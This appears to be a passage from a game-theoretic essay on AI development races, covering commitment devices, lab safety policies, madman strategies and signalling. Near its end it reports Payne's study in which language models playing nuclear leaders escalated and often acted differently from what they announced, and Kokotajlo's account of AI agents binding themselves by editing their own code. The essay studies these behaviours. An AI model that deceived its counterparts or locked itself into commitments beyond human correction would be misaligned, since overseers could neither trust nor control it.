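Rivalry could also add danger without making anyone hurry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions the "unilateralist's curse". If several developers honestly disagree about whether a system is safe to release, the least cautious one decides for everybody. Adding a second developer therefore makes it more likely that somebody will be too optimistic. Yielding would remove this danger only if the more optimistic side yielded, and that side is less likely to yield.

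There is little experimental evidence on this question. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe step forward and an unsafe one that was 50% longer. Each unsafe choice raised the participant's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The planned comparison of the 60% and 90% maximums showed no significant difference in how often people chose the unsafe step. Later analysis showed that people who were behind tended to choose it more. This suggests that competitors may respond more to their position in a race than to the size of the danger. But every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much safer a lone developer would be. The setback also affected only the person who had taken the risk, not both players.

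### Whether the remaining racer would slow down

Even if rivalry causes most of the danger, one side's yielding removes it only if the other side then becomes more careful. The other side might carry on as before because it has already built the data centres, doubts that the first side has stopped, or expects others to join the race.

*Against racing to AGI* argues for restraint but accepts that most of the risks are already present if only one's adversary is racing. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda, an economist there, argues that companies would likewise be "affected anyway" by a catastrophe, so they may as well take part and hope to win. In her model with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, once the industry is large enough, firms keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative.

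*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a case in which one firm's yielding may not reduce the danger at all. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced of two firms has gone beyond what is safe. If the firms start level and one races forever, the danger is the same whether the other races or stops, so p1 equals p2 in the notation above. The model's stable patterns differ from those of chicken. Both firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high they can sustain *pacing*, which means slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last, much as in a stag hunt.

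A firm that is slightly ahead can reduce the danger by slowing down, but only until its rival catches up. In one example, the leader expects the rival to keep racing whatever happens. Slowing down first and racing later is worth 0.3396 to the leader, while racing immediately is worth 0.3448. The safe interval is therefore worth slightly less to the leader than the lead it would give up.

Gan's result is more encouraging. If one of three labs cuts the share of its computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three made the same cut, the chance would fall to about 6%, so one lab's restraint lowers the risk by only about a quarter as much as a common rule would.

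Whether an 18-point reduction is worth the sacrifice depends on how much the lab cares about catastrophe. In Gan's model, a catastrophe costs a lab only the value of its own business. Gan calculates that a lab that yields can expect to end up with about a fifth less than one that keeps racing. A competitor with the payoffs used at the start of this section would do better to yield, since racing against two others would be worth about −6.8 and yielding about −5.6. The same technology could therefore create a game of chicken for a government that cared about its whole population, but not for a company that cared only about its shareholders.

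Some evidence suggests that restraint can spread. In the racing experiment, participants tended to copy their opponents' safe steps as well as their unsafe ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm can convincingly promise to go more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. This makes yielding more useful, but it also departs from chicken, where each driver wants to be the last to swerve. A developer who expects others to follow has a reason to slow down first.

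Yielding works better if the harm stays with whoever takes the risk. Grace compares AI developers to cities that each drag a wooden horse through their gates without knowing whether it holds treasure or enemy soldiers. A city that leaves its horse outside is safe from any soldiers in it, at least at first. Some AI failures could be contained in this way, such as a faulty system that ruins only the company relying on it. But an AI that could defeat one government might well go on to threaten the others.

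### How bad it is to come second

The worse a side considers defeat, the more danger a second racer must add before that side would prefer to yield. The table varies only the payoff for losing, with the risk from one racer fixed at 5%, the payoff for winning at 1 and the payoff for catastrophe at −9.

| Payoff for losing | Risk with two racers above which yielding is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
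| −1 | 16% |
| −3 | 29% |
| −5 | 46% |
| −9 (as bad as catastrophe) | Never |

On these numbers, a government that regards defeat as no better than extinction should never yield, even if a mutual race would almost certainly end in catastrophe. A Lowy Institute commentary predicts that states will behave this way. People who want to make yielding more attractive can therefore try to show both that the race is dangerous and that defeat would be survivable.

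Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, at first thought it better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, according to his memoir, which Polborn quotes. He later set a limit of about three in a million on the chance of destroying the earth. If the bomb would have turned certain defeat into certain victory, the formula for resolve implies that Compton saw the gap between victory and extinction as more than 300,000 times as large as the gap between victory and defeat. Someone with those values would not build an AI that had even a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, and so would be one of the players who prefer to stop rather than a player in chicken.

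The calculated risk was slightly below Compton's limit, so the project went ahead. Polborn regards such precision as fantasy, since the real question was whether the physicists had chosen the right model, and suggests that 1% might have been more realistic. AI developers also have to act on uncertain estimates, so even those strongly averse to catastrophe may go ahead if they can persuade themselves that the risk is tiny.

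Those who think defeat would be intolerable usually argue that advanced AI might give its owner a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power to dominate the world. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a small lead might not be enough. A state might need AI many generations ahead of its rival's, and such a lead is hard to keep. The rival could copy a published model's behaviour by training on its answers, or steal the model itself. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of security against theft, where level five can withstand the most capable states.

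Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that AI development has no clear finish line and that competitors can reproduce each other's advances. It says the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to 2–3, even though the United States tightened chip export controls during that period. It also notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Another Lowy Institute commentary says that being first to build the bomb clearly mattered during the Second World War, but that it is less clear whether coming second mattered much in the Cold War.

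The nuclear comparison is reassuring only if the first state to build superintelligence could not stop others from catching up. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to prevent the Soviet Union from building a bomb. A superintelligence might make prevention much easier, for example by disabling a rival's computers without a war. An intelligence recursion could also widen a lead of two or three months before the trailing state could copy anything. Some opponents of racing reply that such rapid progress would make it harder for the winner to stay in control. That would make winning less valuable, but it would not make losing any safer.

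Anthropic wants democracies to have a commanding lead over China by 2028, partly to avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race". This implies that two close competitors are more dangerous than one that is far ahead, as the game of chicken requires. But Anthropic proposes to hold China back through tighter controls on computing power and on the copying of American models. China would then fall behind whether or not it chose to yield, so its leaders' view of defeat matters as much as Washington's.

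American companies also have an interest in making defeat look frightening. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that AI companies have promoted the idea of a race with China because it serves them. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war". The warning may still be true, but the commercial motive is a reason to look for evidence from people who would not profit from a race.

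Companies can usually survive coming second. In Gan's main example, the winner gets four times as much as each loser, but the losers still have valuable businesses. Customers can switch to a later model, and a company that falls behind once may lead later. Losing is harder to accept for a company that needs a breakthrough to survive, or for a state that expects the winner to disarm it.

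## Can a competitor commit itself not to yield?

Each side would prefer that the other yield, even where yielding itself would remove the danger. One way to make a rival yield is to remove or penalise one's own option to yield, and to do so where the rival can see it. Game theorists call this a *commitment*.

The strategist Herman Kahn gave the best-known example of such a commitment in *On Escalation* (1965). A driver playing chicken at full speed pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window while the other driver watches. The first driver can no longer steer, so the other has to swerve to stay alive. Kahn added that the trick goes badly wrong if the other driver isn't looking or does the same thing.

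### Why losing an option can help

With the payoffs used earlier (T = 1, R = 0, S = −1 and P = −10), the game looks like this. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B yields | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A races | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A throws out the wheel, A can no longer swerve, which removes the top row of the table. B then gets −1 by yielding or −10 by racing, so B yields and A gets 1. Someone deciding alone never gains by having fewer options, but A gains here because B can no longer race in the hope that A will swerve.

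In a prisoner's dilemma with P = −1 and S = −10, throwing out the wheel changes nothing, because both sides would race anyway and get −1 each. A government that sees the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma therefore has nothing to gain from showing that it cannot stop.

### What a commitment needs

A commitment works only if the rival sees and believes it before making one of its own, and if the side that made it can't take it back.

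In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet announced it when an American general sends in bombers. A secret commitment deters nobody, and it makes disaster certain if the rival presses on. If a rival who misses the commitment will press on, a driver who would otherwise have yielded gains by throwing out the steering wheel only when the chance of going unnoticed is below 18%, or about 2% if the crash is worth −100. These are the limits given earlier for a single gamble to win, because relying on an unreliable signal is such a gamble. The author calculated these figures and the others below that use the same payoffs.

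A commitment can work even if the rival doubts it. Suppose B isn't sure whether A's wheel is really gone, and expects A to swerve if A still can. B should yield if there is more than a 10% chance that the wheel is gone, or more than 1% if the crash is worth −100. Because even a claim that is probably false can make B yield, bluffing is attractive, and rivals who know that will believe such claims less.

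Most real commitments attach a penalty to yielding, such as lost money or public humiliation, rather than making it impossible. For A to prefer racing even against a rival who races, the penalty must be larger than S − P, which is 9 with these payoffs and 99 with the deadlier crash. A worse crash therefore makes it harder to commit by staking money or pride.

A smaller penalty for yielding can still make brinkmanship more dangerous. If A loses an extra 2 by yielding, A would accept a 36% risk of a crash to win, up from 18%. If both sides face this penalty and know it, the chance of disaster rises from 10% to 22% under Sorokin and Winter's formula for equal prizes. Neither side gains an advantage, because both are equally stubborn.

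### The rush to commit first

If the first side to commit wins, both will want to be first. Suppose each side decides whether to throw out its steering wheel before it knows what the other has done. If only one does so, the other sees it in time and yields. If both do, they crash. If neither does, they play the ordinary game, where each gets −0.1 on average at the mixed equilibrium.

The decision to commit is then also a game of chicken. At its mixed equilibrium, each side throws out its steering wheel about 11% of the time, so both do so and crash in about 1.2% of contests. Crashes also happen when both keep their wheels, which brings the total risk to about 2%, twice what it was without the option to commit. Each side's average payoff falls from −0.1 to about −0.2, so both would be better off if neither could commit.

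Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that the rush to commit could be worse for advanced AI systems. An agent that looks only at expected consequences will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will itself give in to any threat it believes. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first gets its way. Each is therefore under pressure to commit before it has learned much about the other or thought carefully about what it is committing to. What each agent knows when it decides matters more than when it decides, because an agent can't be swayed by a commitment it doesn't know about.

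In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each alter their own code so that they will always punish bullies. They have slightly different ideas of a fair division, so a request that seems reasonable to one seems like bullying to the other. Years later they meet and go to war. Humans can rarely bind themselves so thoroughly, but an AI system might do so just by editing its code.

Kokotajlo holds these claims tentatively and acknowledges that agents would also have reasons to learn more before committing. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a solution, but within days its author reported a possibly fatal flaw. The author now hopes only that the method would stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster.

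### Spending, debt and promises to win

Companies and governments have cruder ways to commit, the most visible of which is spending enormous sums on data centres. The political scientist James Fearon, whose work Schwartz and Horowitz draw on, distinguished between sinking costs and tying one's hands. A sunk cost is gone whatever happens next, so it can show how much a side values winning, but it doesn't make yielding later any worse for that side. Tying one's hands means arranging to lose something by yielding.

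A finished data centre is mostly a sunk cost. It makes racing cheaper, because the company already has the computing power for the next training run. But the company could stop training more dangerous models and, in much less than a week, switch the same chips to running its existing models for customers.

Debt commits a company more firmly, because interest is due whether or not the company slows down. But lenders want revenue, and may not care whether it comes from a more powerful model or from wider use of an old one. They can also agree to easier terms. If the crash would kill both borrower and lender, no penalty in a loan contract could make yielding worse than crashing. Debt is more likely to have the effect calculated above, where a penalty too small to force either side out makes both hold on longer. It can also make a company yield, since one that can't borrow any more may have to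 stop.

Promises to investors are easier to break. A chief executive can quickly revise a forecast, at some cost to the share price. But if investors disliked the change, the board might replace the chief executive with somebody more willing to race. A company may therefore be harder to stop than any one person in it, so its rivals have some reason to take its plans seriously even if they know its leader is frightened.

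Governments can try to commit themselves by staking their reputations. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may face what political scientists call *audience costs*, meaning punishment by voters for inconsistency. Schwartz and Horowitz cite survey experiments in which Americans punished leaders for retreating from explicit nuclear threats but not from vague ones. A promise to win the AI race is very vague. The Trump administration called its July 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*, but the race has no agreed finish line, so a president could slow the most dangerous work and still announce that America was ahead. National policies can also change quickly. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

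A national policy would be a stronger commitment if it created people and institutions with a stake in continuing it, such as a large military programme. Even then, a rival would have to believe that the government could not override them.

### Handing the decision to a machine

The closest thing to a missing steering wheel would be a machine that carries out a threat and that nobody can stop. A leader might back down at the last moment, but a computer would launch regardless of the consequences unless its programmers had programmed it to consider them.

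During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether full automation would make a nuclear threat more effective. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. All participants first read a version with a vague warning, then one in which Putin explicitly threatened a nuclear attack, to be launched either in the ordinary way or automatically by an AI system.

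The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 British participants, about half of whom read each explicit version. Those who read about automation put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat about 12 percentage points higher than those who read about an ordinary launch, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. In the automation group, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 11% in the other group.

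The first version of the experiment included a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 they asked 117 members of the British Parliament the same question, and each member read both explicit versions in random order.

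| Threat | Average estimated chance of nuclear use | Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 34.3% | 2.5 |
| Explicit, ordinary launch | 38.5% | 2.8 |
| Explicit, automated launch | 39.1% | 3.0 |

The MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more believable than the ordinary one, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or expected backing down to be easier to explain to voters. Making the threat explicit had a larger effect than automating it, both on how believable the MPs found it and on whether they supported crossing the line.

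Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that these effects are modest. The experiments also assumed away the hardest part of making a commitment, which is proving it to the opponent. Participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A real government would be reluctant to show its enemy the code, in case the enemy found a weakness. If automation helped countries get their way, governments would also be tempted to fake it. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a reasonable chance of the system existing may be frightening enough, which fits the 10% threshold calculated above.

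The results apply best to a war over AI. A state that feared sabotage could announce that an automated system would retaliate for any attack on its data centres. Its rival might then hesitate, but a false alarm could start the war that both wanted to avoid.

The ways a player can commit not to yield in Chicken carry over badly to a race in which the disaster is losing control of AI. A company could hand its research to AI systems and claim that it could no longer stop them. If people could still cut the power, the claim would be a bluff. If they really couldn't, they would already have lost control of the AI, so the commitment would have caused the disaster the rival was supposed to fear.

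### Safety policies that depend on rivals

AI companies also publish policies on when they would delay or restrict a dangerous model. A company that promised to stop regardless of what its rivals did would be committing itself to yield. In chicken, a rival who believed the promise could keep going without risking a crash. The two best-known policies now avoid this by making some safeguards depend on what other developers do.

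OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, covers the case in which another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires. It sets three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
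- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its upcoming Astra model.

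Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was stricter and committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

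The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it does promise to delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. But the promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It therefore applies when waiting would put Anthropic at the least competitive disadvantage, and lapses in a close race.

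The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summed up the change as permission to release potentially unsafe models if somebody else did it first. That fairly describes what Anthropic no longer rules out, but the policy doesn't commit the company to race. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. OpenAI and Anthropic can both still yield, unlike Kahn's driver who throws away the steering wheel.

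Anthropic's justification also implies that the company does not see itself as playing chicken. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could be less safe. In chicken, yielding to a racing rival makes everyone safer. Whether Anthropic is right depends on how much danger a second racer adds and on how useful a cautious company at the frontier is. Anthropic has an interest in believing that such a company is useful, because it wants to stay at the frontier, but the belief may still be true.

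Either policy would be easy to change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it does not have to give advance notice. It issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, although most of the changes after the first were small.

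Holden Karnofsky, who led the February rewrite at Anthropic, defends this flexibility. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that the company could always revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself "to the mast". He now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he had believed. AI changes quickly, and a rule written too early can force a company to spend its effort on the wrong precautions. This is close to Kokotajlo's worry about agents that commit before they have thought enough. But a policy that is easy to correct is also easy to abandon under pressure, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company is correcting its policy or abandoning it.

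Laws would be harder to drop than company policies. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Axios (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*) that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to make their voluntary commitments law. California and the European Union now have some legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, is meant to meet them, but OpenAI still writes the framework itself and expects to keep updating it.

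### Promising to slow down if others do

A company might also promise to hold back if its rivals do, and to race if they race. Whether the rivals should believe both parts of this promise depends on which game they are all playing.

| Game | If the rival holds back, does the promiser want to hold back? | If the rival races, does the promiser want to race? |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Yes | Yes |
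| Prisoner's dilemma | No | Yes |
| Chicken | No | No |

In a stag hunt, the company would want to keep its promise anyway, so the main difficulty is convincing the rival of this. In the other two games, the company would be tempted to race once its rival had stopped. A contract with a large enough fine for racing first could remove the temptation.

If only the company signs such a contract, it works in the prisoner's dilemma but fails in chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival knows that if it cheats, the company will race too, and both will end up worse off than if they had held back. But a rival in chicken can cheat and expect the company to yield, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. To prevent this, the company must also make the rival fear that the company would race in response, even though that would mean choosing the crash.

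That fear need not be strong. If the rival is sure that the company will hold back as long as the rival does, a 9% chance of the company racing in response to cheating is enough to deter the rival from cheating. But the promise then depends on a shared risk of disaster, as brinkmanship does. If both sides sign the contract, neither can gain by racing first, so no threat is needed. Rival superpowers, however, would have no court to enforce such a contract.

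Anthropic's policy contains a promise of this kind. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay its own models until it can do so. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether this condition has been met. The slower pace that the biggest labs endorsed in September 2026 raises the same problem.

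AI systems might be able to make such promises more convincingly than people can. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk) describes AI systems that deploy agents bound to instructions that others can inspect. Two of these systems could each commit to cooperate only if the other had made the same commitment. But they could also bind themselves to incompatible demands, like Kahn's two drivers after both had thrown out their steering wheels.

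## Does it pay to seem unafraid of catastrophe?

A competitor that can't commit itself may still win if its rival expects it to hold out. With the payoffs used earlier, a side that values the crash at −10 would accept up to an 18% chance of a crash in order to win, while a side that values it at −100 would accept only about 2%. A government that privately values the crash at −100 therefore gains if its rival believes the figure is −10, because the rival may give up early. The rival has the same reason to hide its own fear.

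### How a small doubt can decide the contest

Seeming unafraid can pay even if the rival sees only a small chance that it's real. Suppose that A and B take turns to hold on or yield, and that each time both hold on there is a 5% chance of a crash. Winning is worth 1, yielding −1 and the crash −10. Everyone knows that B is an ordinary competitor. B thinks there is a 98% chance that A is ordinary too and a 2% chance that A will never yield.

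For B, waiting one more step makes sense only if A has at least a 24% chance of yielding at that step. If A were that likely to yield each time and still held on, B would increasingly suspect that A was the stubborn kind. After 14 steps B would be about 88% sure of this, and waiting would no longer be worth the risk.

B will therefore wait only so long, and an ordinary A can work out how long. That A will not yield just before B gives up, so B gains nothing by waiting for that step and gives up one step sooner. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so B yields at the start, even though A is 98% likely to be bluffing.

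This depends on nobody suspecting B of being stubborn. Suppose instead that A has a 2% chance of being stubborn and B has a 1% chance, in a contest like Sorokin and Winter's with equal prizes and the payoffs above. The author calculates that B then gives way at once half the time, and that the risk of disaster is about 5%. If B looks as stubborn as A, neither gives way at once and the risk returns to about 10%. Each side wants to seem slightly more reckless than the other, but neither gains if they end up seeming equally reckless.

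Real leaders probably don't reason backwards through 14 steps, but they can see the advantage of a reputation for never giving in without doing so.

### Four ways to seem unafraid

A competitor can claim that the danger is small. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, as Dina reported in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026). Weeks earlier, Huang had said AI labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks are compatible, since a lab could lose control of a system that did a lot of harm without ending the world. A side that really believes the danger is tiny will hold out for a long time because it doesn't expect a crash, even if it would hate one as much as anyone.

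A side can also claim that victory is worth more. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. In the same remarks he said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen", so he was claiming both a larger prize and a smaller risk. If winning is worth 3 instead of 1 in the example, the largest single gamble a side would accept rises from 18% to 31%.

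In a January 2026 memo to senior leaders of the US Department of War, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system does what people intend. Read literally, this ranks yielding alone as worse than both sides racing, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A rival that believed it and feared a crash more than yielding would have a reason to yield, but a rival in a stag hunt would have a reason to race. However, the memo is about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, not whether anyone should build superintelligence.

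The third method is to seem irrational. According to the *madman theory*, a leader who seems mad can make threats that no one would believe from anyone else. *Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz 2023) traces the idea to Schelling and the strategist Daniel Ellsberg, and names Richard Nixon and Trump as presidents who embraced it. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus 2019) distinguishes leaders who seem to pursue extreme preferences rationally from those who seem not to weigh consequences at all. A leader with extreme preferences will still take a good enough offer, but it is much less clear what one could offer a leader who ignores consequences.

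The last method is to take risks that the rival can see. In nuclear strategy, Schwartz and Horowitz mention putting forces on hair-trigger alert and letting lower-ranking officers launch weapons, as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in some circumstances. Hegseth takes milder steps in his memo. He tells the department to have the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. He also lists rules on testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate.

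### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A rival should learn little from a bare claim to be unafraid, because a frightened competitor would say the same. A *costly signal* is more informative if a frightened competitor would lose too much by copying it.

Suppose one side could make its rival yield for certain by openly running a 10% risk of a crash, and that winning is worth 1 and yielding −1. If that side values a crash at −10, running the risk is worth −0.1 on average, which is better than yielding. If it values a crash at −100, running the risk is worth −9.1, so it would rather yield. The rival can therefore infer that anyone who runs the risk is the less frightened kind. Any risk between about 2% and 18% would work, because it is high enough to deter the more frightened kind but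 low enough for the less frightened kind to accept. Below 2%, both kinds would take the risk, so the rival would learn nothing from it.

Such signals are harder to read in AI, because a company or an army may cut corners just to get ahead, without wanting to impress a rival. An observer also cannot easily tell whether a competitor has accepted a large risk or failed to notice it.

People can also make their fear credible by giving something up. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" and saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Giving up a career in AI is better evidence of what Coxon believes than a remark in an interview would be, but it is much weaker evidence of what Coxon's former colleagues believe.

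### The record of madmen

Political scientists have tested whether a reputation for madness helps leaders get their way, with mostly discouraging results. In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2020) used news reports to score how mad leaders seemed to others, then looked at how often other states started military disputes with them and how often the target fought back when they started one themselves. The figures here come from a correction to the original study, which had a coding error.

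States were more likely to start disputes with leaders who had a strong reputation for madness, and about 1.4 times as likely to start them with leaders who had a slight one. When a leader with a strong reputation started a dispute, the target was more likely to respond with force. Only leaders with a slight reputation whose countries were militarily weak seemed to benefit. Their targets fought back less often when the leader's country had less than about 40% of the two countries' combined military capabilities.

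This evidence has limits. Strong reputations for madness account for only about 0.5% of the observations on who starts disputes, and Saddam Hussein features in many of the most influential ones. News reports may also call leaders mad because those leaders are already in conflict. The finding that targets resist leaders with strong reputations disappears when McManus averages the reputations over five or ten years, but the finding that such leaders attract disputes holds up much better.

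McManus's explanation is that a target who believes a madman's threats may not believe his promise to leave it alone if it gives in. A reputation for madness therefore makes giving in less attractive, even though it also makes the threat more frightening. Suppose the target sees a 30% chance that the madman will start a war even if it yields. Yielding is then worth −3.7 instead of −1, and the target would accept a 43% risk of war to win, up from 18%.

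Schwartz is somewhat more favourable to the theory. In five survey experiments, seeming mad gave leaders a limited advantage over foreign opponents but reduced their support at home, which could cancel the benefit. In experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, automated nuclear threats made members of the British public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than vague threats did. A leader who wins a dispute by making such a threat may therefore face a better-armed rival afterwards.

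The problem with promises could be even worse when the crash is a loss of control over AI. If a developer convinces its rivals that it doesn't care about safety, they will also expect its AI to be dangerous if they yield and let it finish alone. Under the payoffs used earlier to compare one racer with two, a side should yield to a careful rival, whose AI carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, if racing would raise the risk above about 16%. If the rival seems careless and its AI carries a 30% risk, the side should yield only if racing would raise the risk above about 38%. Seeming careless may therefore persuade rivals to stay in the race, even though seeming determined helps a competitor in chicken.

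### Simulated nuclear crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced a move and then chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Nuclear moves had a 5% to 15% chance of going further than intended, and the opponent could not tell whether this was an accident or a choice.

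| Model | Actions that matched announcements | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Payne calls Gemini "the Madman". It treated its own unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of turns, and it was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. It won a third of its games against the other models, the fewest of the three. Claude did best overall. It usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but often went further once it used nuclear threats or weapons.

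Frightening the opponent seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats or strikes, and after only 18% of the moves that actually used nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet they still used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn.

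GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline because it seemed cautious. It said it would show restraint and did, so its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. When a deadline meant certain defeat, it became far more aggressive, which surprised opponents that had come to expect restraint.

The game's design probably explains much of this. A side gained territory by escalating further than its opponent, and threats of an all-out strike counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Chicken requires a crash to be worse than losing, but every game produced a winner, so a nuclear crash was not clearly worse than losing. The scenarios also included warnings to the models that backing down would lose them allies or even bring down their government. The briefing for one of the two leaders described that leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and all three models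 played that role at some point, so some of the "madness" came from the instructions.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The simulations show how three models, all since superseded, reasoned in a crisis game, not how the people who run AI companies behave.

### What hiding fear does to the debate about AI

If competitors gain by seeming unafraid, outsiders have less reason to trust what they say about risk. An executive who gives a low estimate of the risk may believe it, or may want rivals to expect a long contest. One who gives a high estimate may also be sincere, or may be trying to get others to slow down. Listeners usually can't tell which, and a sincere speaker may have no way to prove their sincerity.

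China's response to Dario Amodei in September 2026 shows how this can spoil a warning. Amodei had published an essay that called for slower AI development and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In response, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The state-run newspaper Global Times treated the essay as an attempt to hold China back.

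The essay expressed two fears that have opposite effects in chicken. Fear of AI itself is a reason to yield, while fear of a Chinese lead, which Amodei called a "grave danger", is a reason to hold on. Amodei could consistently hold both fears. But a Chinese official who saw the contest as chicken could take the fear of AI as a sign that America might yield, and the chip controls as an attempt to make sure China yielded.

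A competitor may also come to believe its own bluff. Imagine a company whose leaders privately think a new system carries a 10% risk of disaster but say 1% in public. Investors, officials and new employees plan around the public figure. Staff who would argue for 10% learn to keep quiet, because a leak would ruin the bluff, and the safety team gets a budget sized for a 1% risk. A few years later, new leaders may know only the public figure. In the earlier brinkmanship example, underestimating the danger by half was enough to make disaster much more likely, and these leaders would be underestimating it by a factor of ten.

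### Reasons to admit fear

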